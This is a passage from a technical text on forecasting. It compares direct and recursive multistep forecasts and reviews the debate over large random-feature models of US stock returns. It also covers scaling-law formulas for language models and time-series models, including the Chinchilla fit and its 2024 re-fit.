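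Kock and Teräsvirta ran a smaller simulation with the same sunspot network, using 100 series of 600 observations. The table gives root mean squared errors relative to the true model.

| Method | 2 steps, recursive | 2 steps, direct | 5 steps, recursive | 5 steps, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ten lags | 1.34 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.31 |
| QuickNet | 1.24 | 1.25 | 180.8 | 1.12 |
| Autometrics | 0.97 | 1.19 | 3.51 | 1.13 |

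At two steps, the recursive Autometrics forecasts were clearly better than the direct ones. At five steps, a few recursive forecasts exploded. A filter that replaced forecasts of implausibly large changes with forecasts of no change reduced the recursive ratios to 1.52 for QuickNet and 1.45 for Autometrics, but raised the direct ratios to about 1.9. Kock and Teräsvirta describe recursion as clearly superior when both methods are filtered. However, the direct forecasts did not need the filter, and without it they were the most accurate at five steps.

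### A comparison on 170 US series

Marcellino and colleagues compared the direct and recursive methods on 170 monthly US macroeconomic series from 1959 to 2002. For most series, forecasts started in 1979 and used only earlier data. All the models were linear autoregressions, with 4 lags, 12 lags, or a number chosen by the Akaike or Bayesian information criterion. The table gives the average ratio of the direct method's mean squared error to the recursive method's, so values above 1 favour recursion.

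| Lags | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 12 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Akaike | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.09 |
| Bayesian | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.05 |

The methods differ little at short horizons, but recursion does better as the horizon grows, as in the one-lag example. Among all eight combinations of method and lag choice, a recursive forecast was best for 70% of the series at 3 months and 81% at 24 months.

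The 35 series for prices, wages and money were an exception. Their average ratio at 12 months was 0.87 with 4 lags, a clear gain for the direct method, but 1.00 with 12 lags. These series depend on values from many months back, so a short one-step model has errors that iteration makes worse, and adding lags removes most of the problem. The earlier tests on consumer prices in 11 countries found a similar advantage for separate 12-month models.

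Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann reach a compatible conclusion from theory and simulations in *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems*. Recursive forecasts do better when estimation error is the main concern, as in small samples and at long horizons, while direct forecasts may do better when the model's dynamics are wrong.

This evidence does not settle the choice for nonlinear models. A linear model has no noise offset and is less likely to produce explosive forecasts, so Marcellino and colleagues' comparison leaves out two of recursion's main weaknesses. With a nonlinear model, a forecaster should test both methods on later data at the horizon that matters and simulate the shocks in the recursive forecasts. Otherwise recursion will look worse because of an offset that simulation could have removed.

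## A test case: forecasting stock returns with thousands of parameters

Monthly stock returns are hard for a flexible model to forecast because they are very noisy and their relationship to the predictors may drift. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) nevertheless argued in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* that models of the US stock market should have far more parameters than observations. Their largest model has 12,000 parameters fitted to only 12 months of data, and critics dispute whether it learned anything from that data.

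### The model and its results

The outcome is the monthly return on a broad index of US shares, minus the return on a safe asset, from 1926 to 2020. The 15 predictors are the previous month's return and 14 standard series, such as the dividend yield, interest rates and inflation. The model turns them into random Fourier features, which come in pairs:

sin(2ω·x) and cos(2ω·x)

Here x holds the 15 predictors and ω holds 15 weights drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. Drawing ω 6,000 times gives 12,000 features, and a ridge regression estimates a coefficient for each. The model is a neural network with one hidden layer, and training sets only its output weights. The forecaster first divides each return by the standard deviation of the previous 12 months' returns. Each month, the forecaster fits the model to the last 12 months, forecasts the next return and invests in the index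 in proportion to the forecast.

Kelly, Malamud and colleagues (2025), in slides titled *The Virtue of Complexity*, report an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.4 for the largest models. The Sharpe ratio is an investment's average return above the safe rate, divided by the standard deviation of that return. The strategy's alpha, the part of its average return that exposure to the market does not explain, has a t-statistic of 2.9. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022), in earlier slides with the same title, report that the strategy almost never bet on a fall in the market and that it cut its investment to nearly zero before 14 of 15 recessions.

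The 2022 slides also state that the strategy nearly doubled the Sharpe ratio of holding the market. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, find that the market had the higher Sharpe ratio from 1931 to 2020, at 0.51 compared with 0.46 for the original strategy at its best penalty. The strategy could still help an investor who combines it with the market. Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, reproduces an information ratio of 0.30, which is the strategy's alpha divided by the standard deviation of the return that the market does not explain. The best combination would then have a Sharpe ratio of √(0.51² + 0.30²), or 0.59.

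Forecast accuracy is much less impressive. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (Chen, Kelly and Malamud, 2025) puts the out-of-sample R² of the best machine-learning models of monthly returns at 1–2%. The paper measures R² against a forecast of zero, which is easy to beat because stocks usually rise. Once divided by past volatility, returns have a mean of about 0.16 and a variance of about 1.2, so a constant forecast of 0.16 would have an R² of about 2%. Guo and colleagues instead measure R² against the average return of the previous 12 months, and their versions of the model have an R² between −2% and 0%.

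### The argument for more parameters

Kelly and colleagues argue that adding features brings the model closer to m, the conditional mean, and that once there are more features than months, it also lowers the variance of the minimum-norm fit. In their theory, the strategy's expected return and Sharpe ratio therefore keep rising with the number of features. They conclude that better approximation helps more than the extra parameters hurt, and they advise forecasters to use as many features as they can compute, together with shrinkage.

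This result concerns the Sharpe ratio, which can improve while squared error remains poor. Suppose that m has a mean square of 0.02 and the noise variance is 0.98. A forecaster who predicts 3m at every date has an R² of −0.06, because the forecasts are three times too large. But tripling every investment triples both the average return and its standard deviation, so the Sharpe ratio is the same as if the forecasts equaled m. A rising Sharpe ratio is therefore not direct evidence that the sum of approximation and estimation error has fallen.

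The theory assumes that total predictability is fixed and, on average, spread evenly across the features. In the actual data, the gains from adding features eventually level off. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025), which follows the same procedure, reports that this happens at about 50 features per observation and uses 600 features for 12 months of data. Nagel reads the original results as showing gains up to at least 100 features per observation.

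### Why the forecast resembles momentum

Nagel focuses on the version with almost no ridge penalty, which fits the 12 training returns exactly. He shows in four steps that this model is close to a simple trading rule.

1. With more features than months, the forecast is a weighted sum of the 12 training returns. Let Z hold the training features, with one row per month, let z hold the current features, and let r hold the returns. The forecast is zᵀZᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹r, so the weights on r depend only on the predictors.
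2. The features enter these weights only through products between pairs of months. For one draw of ω, the sine and cosine products for predictors x and x′ add up to cos(2ω·(x − x′)). Averaging over many draws gives exp(−2d²), where d is the distance between x and x′. The thousands of features therefore reduce to a measure of similarity, which is 0.61 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.14 at a distance of 1.
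3. Most of the predictors change slowly, so the most similar month in a 12-month window is usually the latest one. Recent returns get the largest weights, which makes the strategy a form of momentum: it invests more after the market has risen.
4. When the predictors are volatile, the distances between months are larger and the weights on past returns are smaller. The strategy therefore takes smaller positions in volatile periods.

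The original model also divides each feature by its standard deviation within the window, so the similarity formula is not exact. Nagel finds that forecasts from a slightly adjusted formula have a correlation of 0.93 with the model's forecasts.

Ordinary least squares can learn from data even though its weights also depend only on the predictors. The short window prevents learning here. Nagel points out that with decades of data, the same method could find earlier periods when the dividend yield and interest rates were similar to today's and average the returns that followed. It can only average the past year's returns when the window is 12 months.

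Kelly, Malamud and Zhou interpret the strategy's caution before recessions as something the model learned, but the four steps also allow for Nagel's explanation, that the caution comes from rising volatility in the predictors.

### Tests on altered data

To test this explanation, Nagel built a volatility-timed momentum rule with no regression at all. It gives the latest return a weight of 12/78, the one before it 11/78, and so on down to 1/78, and divides the result by the average variance of the 15 predictors over the same year. When he controlled for this rule as well as the market, the model's alpha fell by about two thirds and its t-statistic fell from 2.4 to 0.9. (The initial figure is below the 2.9 in the slides mainly because Nagel does not divide returns by past volatility. That step can create some predictability by itself, since a constant average return divided by a changing volatility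 is no longer constant.)

He then changed the data in two ways. First, he added an artificial component to the returns so that low returns tended to follow high ones. A model that learned from its training data should have stopped following momentum, or at least stopped investing. Second, he kept the actual returns but rebuilt each predictor after randomly flipping the signs of its monthly shocks. This preserves each predictor's persistence and volatility but destroys much of the information it could contain about returns. The table gives the information ratios.

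| Data | 12,000 features | Volatility-timed momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Returns with artificial reversals | −0.19 | −0.43 |
| Predictors with random signs | 0.23 | 0.39 |

With artificial reversals, the model kept following momentum and lost money, although its negative alpha had a t-statistic of only −1.8. With the rebuilt predictors, it performed almost as well as before. Nagel acknowledges that the second test leaves some information in place, because the volatility of the predictors might forecast returns. A nonlinear model could in principle use this information, but it would have to learn how from 12 observations.

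Nagel also calculated what Sharpe ratio such a model could achieve if the theory behind it were correct. He assumed independent features that all matter equally, as in the numerical examples of Kelly and colleagues. With 12,000 features, 12 months of data and their noise level, the annual Sharpe ratio is 0.017. Even with no noise, it is about 0.10, compared with an information ratio of about 0.30 in the data.

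This follows from the earlier formula for minimum-norm fits. With 12 observations, the fit can recover the signal in only 12 of 12,000 directions, so it misses 99.9% of the signal. A large function class may have removed the approximation error, but the missed signal adds to the estimation error.

### Averages over random draws

The model's forecasts depend on the random draws of ω. Kelly and colleagues measured performance for each set of draws and then averaged the results. Jonathan Berk objected that no investor could earn this average. Daniel Buncic instead averaged the forecasts first and then measured their performance. According to Nagel, Buncic found that performance no longer rose with the number of features.

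Kelly and Malamud reply that an average of many small models is itself a complex model. They are right, since averaging 1,000 models with 12 features each uses 12,000 features in total. A forecaster can therefore get the benefit of complexity without fitting any single large model, much as narrow networks do nearly as well as wide ones after averaging over seeds.

Two other papers concern the limits of the data. Álvaro Cartea, Qi Jin and Yuantao Shi show that measurement error in the predictors can limit the gains from complexity. Hasan Fallahgoul uses information-theoretic bounds to show that samples as small as 12 months are not enough to learn a complex relationship. Nagel considers both papers consistent with his own analysis.

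### The missing intercept

The original regressions have no intercept, although the average scaled return is clearly positive. Guo and colleagues argue that the features therefore act as an intercept. The predictors change slowly, so many features are nearly constant over 12 months, and their coefficients can absorb the average return.

The table gives Sharpe ratios from their replication, in which each month's investment is proportional to the forecast. The models with 12,000 features all use the penalty that gave the highest Sharpe ratio in the original study.

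| Strategy | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 | 1931–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the market | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Average of last 12 returns | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 12,000 features, with intercept | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 12,000 features, no intercept | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| As above, features centred in each window | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

Centring subtracts each feature's average over the window, so the features can no longer act as an intercept, and most of the performance disappears. With an intercept, the strategy's returns have a correlation of 0.97 with those of a strategy based on the 12-month average. *Is Complexity Virtuous?* (Elmore and Strauss, 2025) reports a similar correlation of 0.975 between the forecasts and the 12-month average when the penalty is large.

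The historical average explains less of the original strategy, which has no intercept. Their correlation is only 0.50, and the strategy's alpha after controlling for the average has a t-statistic of 1.8. This is weak evidence that something else, possibly Nagel's volatility timing, contributes to the strategy's returns.

Guo and colleagues also replaced the predictors in each window with a block from a randomly chosen period, leaving the returns unchanged. The model, now with an intercept and a cross-validated penalty, had a Sharpe ratio of 0.43 with the real predictors and averaged 0.43 with the random ones. With a 120-month window, some versions with a small penalty added significantly to the historical average, but the model did not when cross-validation chose the penalty.

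They also point out that double descent occurs even when every true coefficient is zero. For uncorrelated features, the earlier formula for minimum-norm fits then reduces to its noise term. This term falls from σ² with twice as many features as months to 0.001σ² with 1,001 times as many, only because the forecasts approach a constant. So a falling error curve in this range does not show that larger models capture more signal.

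### Effective complexity and implicit regularisation

Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, argue that the criticisms have little bearing on the original theory or findings. They distinguish nominal from effective complexity and emphasise implicit regularisation, the shrinkage that can occur without an explicit penalty, as in a minimum-norm fit.

A linear fit to 12 returns has at most 12 effective degrees of freedom, however many features it uses. When Guo and colleagues chose the penalty by cross-validation, the median was 2.5, including one for the intercept. This explains how a model with 12,000 parameters avoids wild forecasts. But it weakens the claim that the model succeeds by approximating a complicated function, since a fit with so few degrees of freedom can capture little of such a function.

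Kelly and Malamud also object to Nagel's momentum rule as a benchmark because he designed it after seeing how their model behaved. A rule built to imitate a strategy will explain much of its return. The objection does not apply to the 12-month average, which is older and simpler, or to Nagel's tests on altered data. Kelly and Malamud ran a similar test with artificial predictors, and the strategy did not perform as well. Their predictors were persistent but had constant volatility, so Nagel argues that the test removed the volatility timing along with any real information.

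Random features could still produce useful forecasts, despite the evidence against this model. Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, derives the combinations of signal strength and ridge penalty for which such a model has a lower squared error than a forecast of zero. Below a certain penalty, the model cannot beat the zero forecast at any signal strength. If the relationship weakens after the training period, the model needs a stronger signal to beat it, and adding features makes the weakening more harmful. Laguerre uses these results to set a minimum penalty for forecasts of the US market, and reports that the resulting portfolios did substantially better than a short-term reversal strategy.

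Nagel also accepts that complex models can beat simple ones when they have enough data. In related work on choosing among individual stocks, a 30-year window produced much higher Sharpe ratios than a 12-month one, which he considers a sign of real learning. The market-timing model, by contrast, did best with the shortest window.

### A lower bound on predictability

If a model fails because its sample is too small, its R² understates how predictable returns are. Chen and colleagues derive a lower bound on the R² of m itself. Kelly works at Yale and the asset manager AQR Capital Management, Malamud is a consultant to AQR, and Zhimin Chen is at Nanyang Technological University.

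Suppose y = m + ε, where the noise terms ε are independent of each other and of the predictors, and all have variance σ². In a ridge regression with a fixed penalty, each forecast is a weighted sum of the training outcomes, with weights k_s that depend only on the predictors. The training noise adds the sum of k_s·ε_s to the forecast, and this sum has variance σ² times the sum of the squared weights. Let L be the average of the sum of the squared weights over the test months.

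The expected squared error on the test data then has three parts:

- σ², the noise in the test outcomes
- σ²L, the noise that the forecasts carry over from the training data
- the mean squared distance between m and the forecasts that noise-free training data would have produced

The last part is unknown but cannot be negative. In large samples, therefore,

mean squared error ≥ σ²(1 + L)

Dividing by the average squared outcome turns the left side into 1 − R²_OOS, where R²_OOS is the out-of-sample R² against a forecast of zero. It turns σ² into 1 − R²_m, where R²_m is the R² of a forecaster who knows m. Rearranging gives

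R²_m ≥ (R²_OOS + L)/(1 + L)

If R²_OOS is −0.10 and L is 0.4, the bound is 0.30/1.4, or 0.21. Pure noise would give an R²_OOS of about −0.4, so a model that scores −0.10 can be evidence that the outcome is predictable, even though it does worse than a constant forecast of zero. The bound requires no assumption about the shape of m, unlike noise estimates based on similar cases.

Chen and colleagues applied this to the US market and 13 other financial and economic series, with up to 20,000 random features. They trained the models on data from 1933 to 1989 and tested them on later years. For market returns, features of the form max(0, z) gave a bound of about 20%, or 19% after allowing for sampling error at the 95% level. S-shaped features gave 9% after the same allowance. Their best fitted model had an R² of 2%. They infer that returns may be highly predictable by a function that is extremely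 hard to learn.

Their results for the other series offer some support for the method. For the Treasury bill rate, the bound from S-shaped features was 10%, and the best model also reached 10%. Across all 14 series, these bounds correlated at 0.80 with the R² of the best nonlinear model.

The 20% figure would still be remarkable. An R² of 0.20 implies an average squared monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 for a trader who knows m. This is equivalent to an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.7, more than three times the market's.

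### How the bound depends on its assumptions

The derivation relies on the noise having the same variance in the training and test data. Suppose instead that returns are unpredictable, but the noise variance in the training data is only a fraction v of its value in the test data. The training noise then adds less to the forecast error than the formula assumes. R²_OOS is −vL, and the supposed lower bound is

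L(1 − v)/(1 + L)

With L = 0.4 and v = 0.25, R²_OOS is −0.10 and the bound is 0.21, as in the example above, although the true R² is zero. When L is large, the bound is close to 1 − v, so pure noise can produce a bound of nearly 20% if the training variance is 20% below the test variance.

Chen and colleagues recognise that financial data violate the assumption. They subtract each series' mean over the previous 36 months, divide by its standard deviation over the same period, cut off extreme values and remove the correlation between neighbouring months. In simulations with pure noise whose volatility changed over time, the bound still held, allowing for sampling error.

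These simulations generated the noise independently of the predictors, so they are a weaker test than real returns. One predictor measures recent stock-market volatility. If the model gives its largest weights to calm months, the training noise adds less than σ²L to the error, and the bound is too high. The derivation also requires the noise to be independent of the predictors in every period, including later ones. But an unexpected return this month affects next month's predictors, both as the latest return and through ratios such as dividends to prices. The simulations leave out this feedback, and its effect on the 20% figure is unknown.

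The 95% level is also overstated, because the reported figures are the highest bounds over many model sizes. Each bound may be too high by chance, and choosing the highest makes such an error more likely.

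## Formulas that predict error from model size and data

Researchers could refit the stock-return model at many sizes because each fit took little computation. Training a large language model takes too much computation for that, so developers train many small models, fit a formula that predicts error from model size and data, and use it to choose the size of the large one. The best-known formula has one term each for noise, model size and data, which match the three components of forecast error only roughly.

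### The formula and its terms

A language model forecasts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Its loss is the cross-entropy: minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a body of text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted

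L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Their coefficients were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Hoffmann and colleagues derive the formula by splitting error into noise, approximation error and estimation error, with all networks of N parameters as the function class. They also assume that approximation error depends only on N, that estimation error depends only on the amount of data D, and that both follow power laws.

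Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla the formula gives

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

On this reading, 87% of the loss is noise. A loss of 1.69 corresponds to choosing among about 5.4 (e^1.69) equally likely tokens. Halving the size term would take about 8 times as many parameters, and halving the data term about 12 times as many tokens.

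### Dividing a compute budget

Training takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations. With C fixed, raising N by 1% lowers D by about 1%, which cuts the size term by α% and raises the data term by β%. At the best split the two changes cancel:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Barron's balancing rule for hidden units is similar, except that it takes the amount of data as given. Substituting D = C/(6N) and solving for N gives

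N = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/(βB))^(1/(α+β))

The best number of tokens per parameter, D/N, is therefore proportional to C^((α−β)/(α+β)). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) points out that this ratio barely changes with the compute budget C if α and β are nearly equal.

Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated the best split between parameters and tokens with two methods that do not use the formula. One compared models of different sizes at each of nine compute budgets. Both methods implied that parameters and tokens should grow about equally. Work from 2020 had recommended spending a tenfold increase in compute mostly on size, with 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the 2020 study's use of one learning-rate schedule for every run, which made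 short runs look worse than necessary. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) recommends that future studies count total parameters and compute.

As a test, Chinchilla was trained with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, and it outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

### The 2024 re-fit

The published coefficients do not support Chinchilla's own design. At its size, αA/N^α is 0.028 and βB/D^β is 0.046, so the formula favours a smaller model and more data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found out why. They reconstructed 245 of the training runs from the positions and colours of points in a published figure, set aside five outliers and fitted the formula again:

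L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

The original fit had two faults. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflated the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program also averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them, which led it to stop before it reached the best fit. This optimisation error distorted the formula's estimates of the other errors. It also explains why the original confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

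The table applies each set of coefficients to Chinchilla and its compute budget.

| Coefficients | E | Size term | Data term | Best size | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, rounded | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 32 billion | 93 |
| Original, unrounded | 1.69 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 41 billion | 59 |
| Re-fit | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 73 billion | 18 |

The re-fit agrees with Chinchilla's actual ratio of 20 and with the two methods that do not use the formula. The original coefficients attribute twice as much error to shortage of data as to limited model size, whereas the re-fit attributes about the same amount to each and assigns most of the difference to noise.

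Small faults can move the recommended model size this far because the loss is nearly flat around its minimum. Under the unrounded original coefficients, shrinking the model from 70 to 41 billion parameters and adding data lowers the loss by only 0.003. The re-fit is also uncertain, and for budgets of 10^26 operations or more it is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio of 20 minimises only the training loss for a fixed training budget, and that developers often train small models for longer because they are cheaper to run. By the re-fitted formula, a model half Chinchilla's size would reach the same loss with 3.6 trillion tokens. Training it would take 30% more compute, but each forecast would take half as much. The ratio also depends on the kind of model. For models that do not generate text strictly from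 left to right, *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) recommends 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as the Chinchilla rule.

### What the data term contains

The data term includes optimisation error as well as estimation error. The networks in the 2022 study generally saw each token only once, so more tokens meant both more information and more training steps. To separate the two errors, researchers would have to vary the number of distinct tokens and the number of steps independently.

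Hoffmann and colleagues expected the term not to depend on N, the number of parameters, because theoretical convergence rates for this kind of training do not depend on it. Estimation error usually depends on the number of parameters, as in the σ²p/n rule for least squares.

In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on 404 training runs. Extra data generally helped large models more, whereas an extra token would lower the loss by the same amount in small and large models if the size and data terms were added. The part of the loss that unlimited data would remove must then be greater in large models, as we would expect from σ²p/n.

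They propose

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

which reduces to the original formula when k = 1. A value of k below 1 makes extra data more useful to larger models. On their own set of 134 runs, this formula cut the average error in predicting three much larger runs from 5.2% to 0.7%. On the 404 runs, the corresponding improvement was only from 2.5% to 2.3%, although the gains were clearer when only size or only data went beyond the fitted range. The additive formula did worst when a model had far too much or too little data for its size. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) likewise reports that the additive formula describes the original runs well but predicts worse as the gap in compute between fitted and held-out runs widens.

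Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives a maximum instead of a sum. Apart from smaller terms,

L(N, D) = E + max(A/N^α, B/D^β)

so that only the scarcer resource matters. The sum and the maximum are two ends of one family. Write a for the size term and b for the data term. The expression (a^(1/k) + b^(1/k))^k equals a + b when k = 1 and approaches the larger of the two as k falls to zero. If both terms are 0.08, the sum is 0.16, k = 0.5 gives 0.11 and the maximum is 0.08. The interaction that Videau and colleagues measured favours a formula between the two ends. A strict maximum would mean that when data are scarce, a larger model has almost no advantage, whereas their runs show gradual gains from both resources.

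Majumdar obtains the additive formula as a special case when the two terms are balanced. But if they are equal, their sum is twice their maximum, so the special case requires different values of A and B. Majumdar derives the exponents by assuming that patterns of dependence in text decline in strength as a power, ν, of their rank. In the simplest version of the theory, α/β = ν/(ν + 1). The re-fitted ratio of 0.95 implies a ν of about 19, which would make the second-strongest pattern about a millionth as strong as the first. The exponents' standard errors allow a much smaller ν, so the re-fit is a weak test of the theory.

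### The entropy floor

Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of natural text, which is the loss an ideal forecaster would have. No model has reached this loss. They estimate E by extrapolating to unlimited parameters and data, so it has the same weaknesses as any noise estimate from a learning curve.

The estimate of the floor, E, was 1.69 in the original fit and 1.82 in the re-fit. It rises to 1.89 if Besiroglu and colleagues keep the five outliers, which had very few tokens for their size. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) obtained about 1.87 on a different collection of text, with α and β forced to be equal. The 2020 formula has no constant term, so its predicted loss falls toward zero as parameters and data grow. By the re-fit, Chinchilla's loss is only 0.16 above the floor. Including five of the 245 runs raises the floor by 0.07, which is nearly half of that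 gap. The re-fit's standard error of 0.03 for E does not include this uncertainty, because it is calculated with the form of the equation and the choice of runs held fixed.

Even a precise estimate of the floor would apply only to one collection of text, one method of splitting it into tokens and one maximum context length. Majumdar divides the floor into a part that further context could remove and a part that reflects real ambiguity, such as differences in taste. Retrieved documents can lower the floor because they act as new predictors, but adding parameters cannot.

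### Two other splits of cross-entropy

Jeon and Van Roy (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, divide the loss into four parts:

- Bayes error, the loss of a forecaster who knows the true process
- misspecification error, which remains after unlimited training data
- estimation error, which comes from uncertainty about where training would end up with unlimited data
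- inferential error, the gap between the network's forecast and the best forecast anyone could make from its weights

Misspecification error is similar to approximation error but not identical. Jeon and Van Roy measure it from the network that training approaches in the long run, which may be worse than the best network of that size. If training settles on a poor solution, they count the shortfall as misspecification error, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues include it in the data term.

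They then set the inferential error to zero and derive an upper bound on the loss for networks with one hidden layer. The best model size under this bound grows in proportion to the amount of data when the budget is large. Their simulations are consistent with this, although they used at most about 150,000 training cases. The bound also implies that a larger share of the budget should go to parameters when inputs are more complex, such as longer histories of text.

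Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, use the rank of the correct token in the model's list of candidates. Suppose that it ranks first in 60% of cases and second in 40%, and that its typical probability (the geometric mean) is 0.7 when it ranks first and 0.2 when it ranks second. The loss of 0.858 then has three parts:

- error-entropy, 0.673, the entropy of the 60–40 split in ranks
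- self-alignment, 0.079, the mismatch between that split and the relative sizes of 0.7 and 0.2
- confidence, 0.105, which is −log(0.7 + 0.2)

Across 32 models, only error-entropy fell reliably as a power of model size. It made up about 90% of the loss in small models and a smaller share in large ones. Yan and colleagues offer this as the reason improvement in the total loss slows down.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. On a log scale, a power law explained 86% of the variation in error-entropy between models on Wikipedia text and 84% of the variation in total loss. On a collection of web pages, it fitted total loss better than error-entropy in two of the three model families. These power laws also had no floor, so constant noise alone would make the decline in total loss appear to slow. Error-entropy must have a floor too. If two tokens have true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a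 forecaster who knows them exactly still has an error-entropy of 0.673, and this is their entire loss. The decomposition therefore does not separate noise from reducible error.

### How far back a time-series model should look

Language models usually predict better with more preceding text, but a longer look-back can make a time-series forecast worse. In *Scaling Law for Time Series Forecasting*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) explain that more history lowers the irreducible noise by adding predictors, but also gives the model more to learn.

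They describe a look-back window by its intrinsic dimension d, roughly the number of independent ways in which such windows vary. Their model divides the possible windows into N regions and fits a linear forecast in each. With plenty of data, and leaving out the part of the error that does not depend on d and the error from curvature within regions, the loss is

c/((z − 1)d^(z−1)) + sNd/D

where D is the number of training cases, s measures the noise, c measures how much the missing history matters, and z measures how quickly successive dimensions lose importance. The first term is noise that more history would remove. The second is estimation error, and Nd/D resembles the ratio of coefficients to observations in σ²p/n. The loss is lowest at

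d = (cD/(sN))^(1/z)

so the best look-back grows with the amount of data and shrinks as the model gets larger. The table uses z = 2, c = 1 and sN/D = 0.01.

| Dimension d | Missing history | Estimation | Total | Total with four times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.250 | 0.213 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.125 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.100 |
| 40 | 0.025 | 0.400 | 0.425 | 0.125 |

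Quadrupling the data doubles the best dimension from 10 to 20. If data are so scarce that the model memorises its training cases, the best dimension grows much more slowly, in proportion to log D/log log D.

In experiments on standard datasets such as electricity-transformer readings, road traffic and weather, Shi and colleagues found that there is a best look-back, which gets longer with more data. The formula A + B/D^α fitted the effect of training data well. A similar formula fitted the effect of network width, except where the larger networks had too little data and overfitted. Shi and colleagues recommend comparing models at the best look-back for each, because using the same look-back for both can favour either model.

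### Does size help in forecasting?

Li, Chen and Tang (2025), in *Does Scaling Law Apply in Time Series Forecasting?*, doubt that larger forecasting models perform well enough to justify their size. Their model, ALinear, splits a series into a trend and a seasonal component and fits a linear forecast to each. It needs fewer than 19,000 parameters to forecast 96 steps from 96 past values. They report that it consistently outperformed networks with more than 100 times as many parameters on seven benchmark datasets.

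Every model in that comparison received only 96 past values. This short window limits what any model can learn from history, so the comparison may not reveal an advantage that larger networks would have with longer inputs. It does show that a suitable structure can matter more than size on small datasets with short inputs.

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models*, studied general-purpose forecasting models, which their developers train in advance on many series and users then apply to new series without retraining. The study covers 21 such models on 23 tasks, with 18,768 combinations of model, task, input length and forecast horizon. R is a model's absolute error divided by that of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier. The fitted law, with natural logarithms, is

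log R = 0.966 + 0.0429 log h − 0.362 log L − 0.00185 log N · log L + 0.0222(log L)²

where h is the number of steps forecast, L is now the number of input steps and N is the number of parameters in millions.

With an input of 2,048 steps, increasing the number of parameters tenfold multiplies the error by exp(−0.00185 × 2.30 × 7.62), or 0.968, a reduction of about 3%. For a model with 100 million parameters, lengthening the input from 1,024 to 2,048 steps gives the same reduction. Lengthening the input further stops reducing the error at about 4,200 steps for a model of this size and 4,600 for one ten times larger. If the law held for inputs as short as 96 steps, a hundredfold increase in parameters would reduce the error by only 4%, and a better-suited small model could plausibly make up that difference.

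The law has no noise floor, so at a fixed input length its predicted error falls towards zero as the number of parameters grows. This is impossible if the series contain noise. The missing floor makes little practical difference, because halving the error at 2,048 steps would take more than 10^21 times as many parameters. But without it, the law cannot be used to estimate how much of the remaining error is noise.

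The theory in the same paper does include a floor. A forecaster estimates r of the p coefficients in a rule from L past observations and ignores the rest. If each coefficient contributes a variance of 1 before any data arrive, the expected squared error is

σ² + r/(1 + cL) + (p − r)

where c is the amount of information in each observation. The three terms are noise, estimation error and the cost of ignoring coefficients, which is an approximation error. Using one more coefficient lowers the error by cL/(1 + cL). With c = 0.01, that is 0.5 after 100 observations and 0.9 after 900, so extra capacity is worth more when the history is longer. The fitted law has the same interaction between N and L.

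Dai and colleagues refitted the law without Toto 2.0, a family of five models with 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters, and then tested it on those models. Averaged over forecast horizons, its predictions were off by 1.1% at 2,048 input steps and 1.5% at 4,096. The law implies that error falls by about 9% across that range of sizes, so prediction errors this small are real evidence for the effect of size. But for individual combinations of conditions, the law is off by about 10% on average, three times the effect of a tenfold increase in parameters. It also has no term for the amount of training data, so a developer could not use it to divide a compute budget between model size and data, as Hoffmann and colleagues did.

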